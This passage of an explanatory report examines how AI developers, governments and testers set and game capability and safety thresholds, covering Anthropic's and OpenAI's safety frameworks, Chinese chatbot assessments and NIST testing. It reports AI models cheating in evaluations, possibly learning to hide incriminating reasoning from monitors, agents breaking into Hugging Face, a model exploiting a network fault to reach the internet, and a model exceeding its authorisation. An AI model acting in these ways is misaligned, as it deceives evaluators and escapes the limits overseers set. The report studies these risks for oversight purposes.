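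AI testers can read the model's written reasoning, a source of evidence that the emissions regulators lacked. That reasoning is useful only as long as training does not teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI had avoided training against the written reasoning. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

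## Safety thresholds that AI developers set for their own releases

METR was trying to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. Developers also test their own models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the largest developers have published rules for acting on the results. These sets of rules are called frontier safety frameworks, and they are a form of benchmark gating. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the time. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

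### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) sets thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which Anthropic groups into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At the time, all of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
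| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals |
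| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. If so, staff worked out who might misuse the model and how, ran tests, tried to bring out its dangerous abilities and forecast how much it might still improve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision and shared it with the board.

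Unless Anthropic could show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the trained settings needed to run a copy. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

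### The advantage of a low score

Unlike a company selling radiation portals, which gains from a high score, a developer testing for dangerous abilities gains from a low one, because a high score brings expense and delay. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. If a dangerous model wrongly gets a low score, most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

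The easiest way to game a test for dangerous capabilities is to try less hard to make the model succeed. A tester can ask each question once, give the model no tools, or leave in place the training that makes it refuse. Repeated attempts inflate a supplier's result in an ordinary acceptance test, but they are necessary here. Suppose a model gets a dangerous step right in 10 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt records 10 per cent, but a criminal who can try 20 times and recognise a correct answer has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). By the rule of three, even 30 attempts without a success would not rule out a 10 per cent success rate.

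Version 2.2 covered much of this. It required testers to use models without any safety training that could hide an ability, and to give those models at least basic extra training to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason in writing first, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Nothing suggests that anyone left out these steps on purpose. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, so it moved to a six-month interval. It also dropped two specific rules, one that set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation and one that required a sixfold safety margin.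 It replaced them with a general duty to match the effort an attacker would make, which is much harder for an outsider to check than a percentage.

The incentive to score low has limits because developers also want to advertise what their models can do. A company that promotes a model's ability to program unsupervised for days can't easily claim that the model would be useless to a hacker. A missed danger could also ruin the developer's reputation. These pressures are weakest, however, for abilities that have no market, such as helping with weapons.

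### The insider clause of May 2025

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first use of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet.

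The security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is meant to stop people stealing model weights. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard would therefore not cover an ordinary engineer acting alone whose job came with such access.

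Anthropic called for less protection against theft by staff because such theft added little to the dangers in question. It thought amateurs were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them, than through a theft. The danger at the AI R&D-4 threshold was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, and it could do that without being stolen.

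Critics outside the company answered that a thief could share the weights, giving many people a model without safeguards. They also pointed out that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold. A model just below AI R&D-5 could greatly speed up a rival's research and would be well worth stealing. The standard still covered organised criminals, but they often get in by taking over an employee's account. These objections are stronger for AI research than for weapons, where Anthropic's comparison of jailbreaks with theft is plausible.

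The change was gaming by this report's definition, since it made the standard easier to meet without making the weights any safer. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old standard, but it may instead have met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or found the wording impractical only when it had to apply the standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but that depends on how many employees could obtain the access in question, and the published explanation gives no figure beyond a "relatively small number" who might be capable of theft.

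### When models pass the quick tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy specified evaluations in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or give false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change also removed a pass mark that the company could not reinterpret after seeing the results.

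The evidence then became harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. A low score on these tests can show that a model is safe in this respect, because a model that doesn't know the basics can't guide anyone through the hard parts, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

Bayes' rule shows how such a test becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass a biology quiz, but only 20 per cent of harmless ones. A fail divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 80, and a pass multiplies them by about five. Once 95 per cent of harmless models can also pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. A fail would still be informative, but models no longer fail such quizzes.

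Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, a study in a working laboratory, to get more direct evidence. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. For biological weapons, Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the doubt.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model failed at a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to judge whether it could also do all the work of a junior researcher. No quick test covers months of choosing experiments, noticing mistakes and responding to colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus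 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A company can make such an assessment by asking its own researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. They know the work better than anyone, but they also know which answer allows the launch, and many would benefit from the launch. A survey would be better evidence if, before anyone used the model, the company fixed the questions, the respondents and the share of "yes" answers that counts as crossing the threshold.

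Declining confidence that a model is below the AI R&D-4 threshold is hard to reconcile with a rule that required Anthropic to treat unresolved doubt as a crossing. But the company gained little by deciding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards in use, and it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which resembled the written case that a crossing would have required. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, because it did not want to rely on the subjective assessments alone.

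### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and addressed the same sabotage risk with a new one, which applied to any widely trusted AI system that might plausibly carry out sabotage. The new threshold may therefore have covered more models than the old one. The larger change was to Anthropic's promise to pause, a change that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as part of the policy's most significant update so far.

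Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that the required safeguards were in place, it would restrict deployment and further training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models able to speed up AI research dramatically:

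- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until it matches them.

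If several developers are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise applies.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stop while others continue, it says, the careless ones will set the pace and those who stopped will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that the tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that the US government had turned towards competition, and that some safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave Business Insider "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons.

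Every developer can use this argument at once, including the one the others cite as their reason to continue. Anthropic answers that governments or outside bodies have to bind all developers, which is consistent, but no rule binds everyone until those bodies act. Whether a pause by one developer would help depends on facts that nobody has established, such as whether competitors or regulators would respond to it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

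Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was more honest because readers can see that it is gone.

The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word is partly about a footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to regulate. The employee who led the rewrite makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post replied that staff had never described the policy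 as depending on other companies, and called the move to a conditional policy "massive". Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken.

The texts support the critics on the size of the change, though the old promise was never absolute. Anthropic previously promised to pause by default, with a possible exception because of a competitor. It now goes ahead by default and promises a delay only if competitors are far behind or equally careful. It added in April that it remained free to pause in other cases, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but an outsider cannot hold a company to such wording.

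Version 3.0 replaced the promise with public goals and a report on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The goals are not commitments, but some are specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic assessed its own result, but it had chosen the comparison eight months earlier.

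### Thresholds reworded as models improved

Anthropic also rewrote two of the thresholds themselves. In May 2026 it changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.3, May |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
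| How much help | Significant help in making and using a weapon | Enough to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new wording is stricter about harm, since a weapon no longer has to be far worse than the pandemic to count, but looser about how much a model can help before it crosses the threshold. A model that saved an expert team a year of work but could not replace the specialist they lacked could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

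Anthropic said the new version of the threshold better tracks the danger. That is reasonable, because "significantly help" could describe a good search engine, while a shortage of specialists is a real obstacle to an attacker. But according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presents the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The change seems substantive, since a model could significantly help an attacker without replacing a specialist.

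The threshold for automated AI research changed more often. Version 2.2 gave a figure of a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods. Since July 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and it is plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

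The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year in the best period and still does with AI tools, but would now grow threefold a year without them. The tools have doubled the pace, because threefold annual growth would take two years to reach ninefold, yet the threshold isn't met. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect it. But some of the safeguards it recommends at this threshold address AI systems that do much of the research and could manipulate the evidence about their own safety, a danger that can exist even if progress doesn't speed up.

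The burden of proof also changed. Version 2.2 treated a model as having crossed the research threshold if there was doubt about whether it had, whereas under version 3.4 a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic determines that it has. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under version 2.2, that uncertainty might well have triggered the safeguards.

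The next day, 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold after all, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic applied the rule properly. The announcement is also evidence against the idea that a developer will always find a reason to say it has not met its own threshold.

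However, the filing had a different audience from a system card. A company selling shares has to warn investors of risks, and some investors may find rapid self-improvement attractive. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might soon reach the threshold and had not always noticed accelerations promptly. The company added that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

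Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold requires a delay only in the two competitive situations. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless described a six-week delay to new models that would last until January and continue if he was not satisfied with progress on safety, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA*. He said that no incident had prompted it. The decision shows that the company will delay models even when no rule requires it, but also how much now depends on the judgement of its leaders, who can end the delay at their discretion.

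### OpenAI's ratings and the model it held back

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models as High or Critical in a few dangerous fields. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical one could create new ways. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment. The clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote and has the same weakness, because one careless release could justify a second, which could justify a third.

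When unsure of a model's risk, OpenAI has sometimes chosen the more cautious rating. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, although it had not established that the model met that threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the same precaution, which removes much of the advantage of weak testing because a developer can no longer avoid the safeguards with an inconclusive result. The precaution was also easier to take because OpenAI could still sell a model rated High.

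In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin reports that by August GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The general version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the model's full abilities.

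OpenAI gave its model the worst rating on its scale and then released it in restricted form. The company changed its rules just as they began to constrain it, as Anthropic had in May 2025 and as the SBInet office did when it relaxed its requirements just before testing. OpenAI's rewrite did more than loosen the rules, because the restrictions were real safeguards and the new monitoring was expensive. Outsiders could judge such a change better if the company kept testing the model against the old rules as well as the new ones and published both results.

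GPT-6.1 Astra provides better evidence that a developer's own safety threshold can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough.

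On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. As a precaution, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The shelved release shows less about thresholds for weapons or hacking. A model that exceeds its instructions is both defective and dangerous, so holding it back served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as public safety. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and another incident after the Hugging Face attack would have been very damaging. A stricter test of its release threshold would be a model that customers liked, that competitors were about to match, and that endangered only third parties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly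 on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

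## Government pass marks for AI systems

China bars developers from releasing a chatbot to the public until the government is satisfied with its answers. Rules issued in July 2023 cover generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its safety and file the assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The assessment covers political content as well as more familiar harms.

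The numbers come from two Chinese technical documents, both titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, TC260-003, in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the second, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Chinese AI companies, including Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business, helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

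Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to people's rights and, for specialised services such as medical advice, answers that are badly wrong or useless.

### The question banks and the pass marks

The provider writes three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from them.

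| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 for each check | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The provider is supposed to update it every month. Under the 2024 document, people check one sample of answers, a keyword search checks a second, and a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories) checks a third. The 2025 standard combines the two automatic checks into one.

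The two refusal tests make crude gaming harder because they reward opposite behavior. A model that refused every question would do very well on the second bank but fail the third. A model that refused all political questions would probably also fail the third bank, which must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The CAC also limits refusals in its own tests, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

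These numbers are less binding than they look. The 2025 standard has only the 90 per cent rate in its main text, and puts the bank sizes, samples and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260 said in 2024 that the first bank "should" have 2,000 questions, and that missing a "should" provision did not affect the overall conclusion. So a provider with 1,500 questions could apparently still report that it fully met the requirements, though the regulator might have objected.

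### What the 90 per cent rate can show

A pass rate of 90 per cent on 1,000 questions allows 100 unsafe answers. If p is the share of such questions that the model would answer unsafely, the acceptance formula gives:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=0}^{100} C(1000,i)\,p^{i}(1-p)^{1000-i}$$

A model with a true rate of 8 per cent has a 0.99 chance of passing. At 10 per cent the chance is 0.53, and at 12 per cent it is 0.03. The curve is much steeper than those for the helmet tests because the sample is larger, so luck matters only for a model close to the limit.

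But p measures the model only on one provider's questions. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones. If a quarter of the question bank is hard, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 8 per cent, and the model almost certainly passes. If half the bank is hard, the rate is 12 per cent and the model almost certainly fails. Both banks could follow the rules, which set a minimum number of questions for each risk but no level of difficulty. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider also chooses the subjects of the other 870.

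The provider also writes the criteria for judging answers. If its reviewers miss a quarter of the unsafe answers, a model that gives unsafe answers 12 per cent of the time appears to do so 9 per cent of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 3 per cent to 88 per cent. Some of the risks, such as harming the national image, leave a lot of room for interpretation. A larger sample would not correct either problem.

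The test questions concentrate on risky subjects, but most people ask chatbots about other things. The 90 per cent figure therefore does not mean that regulators accept unsafe answers in a tenth of ordinary conversations, and the score is a poor guide to how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in everyday use.

### The regulator's own test

Under the 2024 document, the provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part must all sign the report, though one person may sign in two of these roles. All the signers have an interest in the launch, just as most of the people who approved SBInet had an interest in it passing.

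A provider that misses a requirement can still submit its report. It then states that it has "partially" met the requirements overall, and it can explain how another measure achieves the same effect or how it plans to comply later. The provider's own assessment therefore doesn't determine whether it can launch.

The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two stages of government testing. The provincial internet office reviews the company's documents and runs its own safety test. If the model passes, the national office reviews the documents again and does a technical evaluation. The company must hand over its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, and test accounts for the model with and without its added moderation layer.

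The regulator's test can correct for an easy question bank if the regulator uses its own questions. Davies (2024) reports in *Communist AI?* that CAC officials test models with questions on sensitive political topics and on President Xi Jinping. But Bit Wise writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that there is no official information about what the regulator tests. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024, and some said that the CAC had outsourced tests to other agencies. Sources also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents, and practice may have varied by province.

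After a failed provincial test, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model in response to the office's feedback and resubmits. If the model fails at the national stage, the company has to file again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can keep adjusting the model and trying again, although some may be stuck for a long time. The regulator can still keep a model off the market, so the system works more like licensing than simple registration.

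The regulator runs its test through accounts on the company's service, so the company's computers receive every question and the company could learn them. If the regulator repeats those questions in a retest, the company can correct its answers to them and leave its answers to similar questions unchanged. Whether this happens depends on how often the regulator changes its questions, which it has not disclosed.

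It is also hard to tell how strict the test is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. It had listed 190 by August 2024. That May, the news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had registered. This is not a pass rate, because universities and other research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have intended to release them.

Many products avoid the full process. An app that directly uses a model already on file needs only a lighter registration, and the Guangzhou municipal government does not ask it for a safety assessment report. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, updated August 2026) describes both routes as still in place. The arrangement saves regulators from testing the same model hundreds of times. However, an app can give the model new instructions or a new personality, and the original pass does not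 show how the model will behave with them.

### Evidence that companies prepare for the test

Chinese companies tune their models with the test in mind. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said testing took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described repeated fine-tuning (extra training to adjust a model's behaviour) until the CAC was satisfied. 9to5Mac (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies help companies pass, much as tutors prepare pupils for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies may spend much of their time on paperwork.

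The national standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then testing it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard does not require the provider to keep those questions out of its final assessment. A provider that used the same questions for both would repeat the mistake of the Nevada portal tests while following the standard's advice.

Filters outside the model can also change its answers. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that Qianwen and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's political answers were more consistent.

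A company would be gaming the test if it switched on a filter only for the regulator, and none of these reports suggests that any company has. A filter that runs for every user in China is not gaming, because it changes the service in the same way as the test. The 90 per cent rate in the national standard also applies to the model's output before filtering, and the regulator can use the two kinds of test account to compare filtered and unfiltered answers. If most of the censorship comes from filters, some models might struggle to pass without them, but the downloaded versions may differ from those companies filed.

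The evidence that Chinese companies pass without making their services safer is weak. The reports show preparation and filtering, but none compares a model's test score with its answers to ordinary users. Neither the companies nor the regulator publishes the test results needed for that comparison.

### NIST's face-recognition evaluations

NIST designs and runs its own tests of face-recognition software, using its own computers and images that it does not give to developers. A developer wraps its software in a standard interface, encrypts it and sends it to NIST free of charge, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the evaluations.

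*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST's precautions. NIST supplies no training images. It provides some images for checking that the software gives the same output at NIST as at the developer's office, but these may not resemble the test images. The software may not adapt to the test data or contact any server. If NIST catches the software attempting either, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports.

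Developers still know what kinds of images to expect, because passport and visa photographs follow a published standard and sample police photographs are publicly available. This is fair, since customers need software that works on those kinds of photographs.

A developer may submit one algorithm every four months in each of the main tracks. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow how fast developers can tune to the test data and to save computing time. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page updated in April 2025, still lists the limit, although NIST reserves the right to change it. At that rate, a single developer would need almost nine years to submit the 27 variants Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena. NIST also requires an organisational email address and a substantial website, which makes it harder to enter more often under invented names.

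The way NIST publishes results also leaves developers less room to choose which entries are shown. It publishes results soon after each test, normally lists a developer's two most recent algorithms even if an older one was better, and archives old reports. Developers can submit a corrected version of software that crashes or runs too slowly, so some failed attempts may stay private, but these are technical failures rather than poor scores.

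The tests are also large enough that luck has little effect on the scores. For a 2019 study of how error rates differed between groups of people, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Developers can still tune their algorithms to the test, because they receive a new score every four months and can keep whatever changes improved it. But they learn much less from three scores a year than a company learns from constant feedback on questions it wrote itself.

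NIST reports error rates and leaves the pass mark to buyers. Customers often expect a NIST evaluation, and many public and private contracts explicitly require one, according to *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* in the trade publication Biometric Update. The article gives no figures or examples, so it does not show how much weight agencies put on the scores. A contract that requires only that NIST has evaluated an algorithm provides little protection, because NIST has also evaluated software with high error rates.

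An agency can make better use of the results by choosing the comparison closest to its own work and setting a maximum error rate for it. A passport gate, for example, compares a photograph taken at the airport with one from a travel document, so NIST tests comparisons between different types of image. The agency also needs to check that the supplier is selling the version NIST tested, because a developer could submit a slow, accurate algorithm and sell a faster one. NIST publishes processing times, which would help the agency notice the difference.

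Face recognition suits this kind of test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST can run the whole system itself. Chatbots are harder to test this way because grading their answers often requires judgement, and the most capable models usually run on their developers' computers.

### Duties without a pass mark

Other governments mostly tell developers to test or be audited without specifying a score. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also document the work and reduce any serious risks they find. The article does not set a number of questions or a pass rate. These duties have applied since August 2025.

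Article 9 of the Act requires that systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, be tested against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Such a rule would have stopped DNDO from changing which portal results counted after the tests. But the provider normally chooses the thresholds and can still set them too low. These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An amendment that took effect in July had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported.

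Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a company skipped a promised test or changed a threshold without saying so. How much an audit limits the company's control depends on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor runs tests or only reads the company's records. If the auditor only checks that the company followed its own rules, a company with weak rules can pass.

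President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, so a company that disliked an auditor's findings could ignore them, though that would hurt its reputation.

The accord leaves developers the most control because they can decide whether to be tested at all. Among the binding rules already in force, the European ones leave developers more control than the Chinese ones. A European developer chooses most of the tests and decides what result is good enough, much as it does under its own safety framework, although regulators can demand its documents and evaluate the model themselves. A Chinese provider also writes and marks its own test, but it must reach a fixed score and then satisfy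 a regulator that tests the model again. NIST gives developers the least control over the test, but taking part is voluntary, and the result restricts sales only if a buyer decides it should.

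## Hardware-testing safeguards applied to AI models

Buyers of hardware protect their tests in six main ways. They use an independent tester, fix the procedure beforehand, keep the test items secret, test until the system fails, check that the product they receive is the one they tested, and retest after a change. AI evaluators have begun to use some of these safeguards, and a few of the safeguards are easier to apply to software than to a helmet or a radar.

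### The Pentagon's independent test office

The office that allowed 17 penetrations in the helmet test is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, and the Senate must confirm its director (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). In an operational test, troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. The armed services run these tests, and the office oversees them and reports on the results, but it does not buy or build weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) says the testing office was created because of concerns that the services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

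In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. His memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), said "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were affecting how quickly the Pentagon could deploy weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

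GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 30 in the following month and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for other reasons. Even with about a third fewer programmes, the office's workload rose from three programmes per civilian post to nearly four.

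The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. They had an interest in saying so, but GAO agreed that the cuts limited how widely and deeply the office could check. It also credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. Undocumented shortcomings may take years to emerge, so it is too early to assess the consequences.

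Some weapons avoid most of this oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had asked the office to explain within 60 days how the reorganisation affected its work. By May the office had not done so, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

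A test office can therefore be legally independent and still lack the staff to do its job. Independence doesn't guarantee a good threshold either, since the same office set the helmet limit without data on helmets.

### Homeland-security systems deployed before passing

Even a well-staffed tester has little effect if the buyer deploys the system anyway. GAO's *Homeland Security Acquisitions* (2017) covered 26 major programmes at DHS, which bought SBInet and the radiation portals. By January 2017, 14 of them had deployed equipment or software before meeting all their key performance parameters, which are a system's most important requirements. Nine had met all of theirs, and three had not yet deployed anything.

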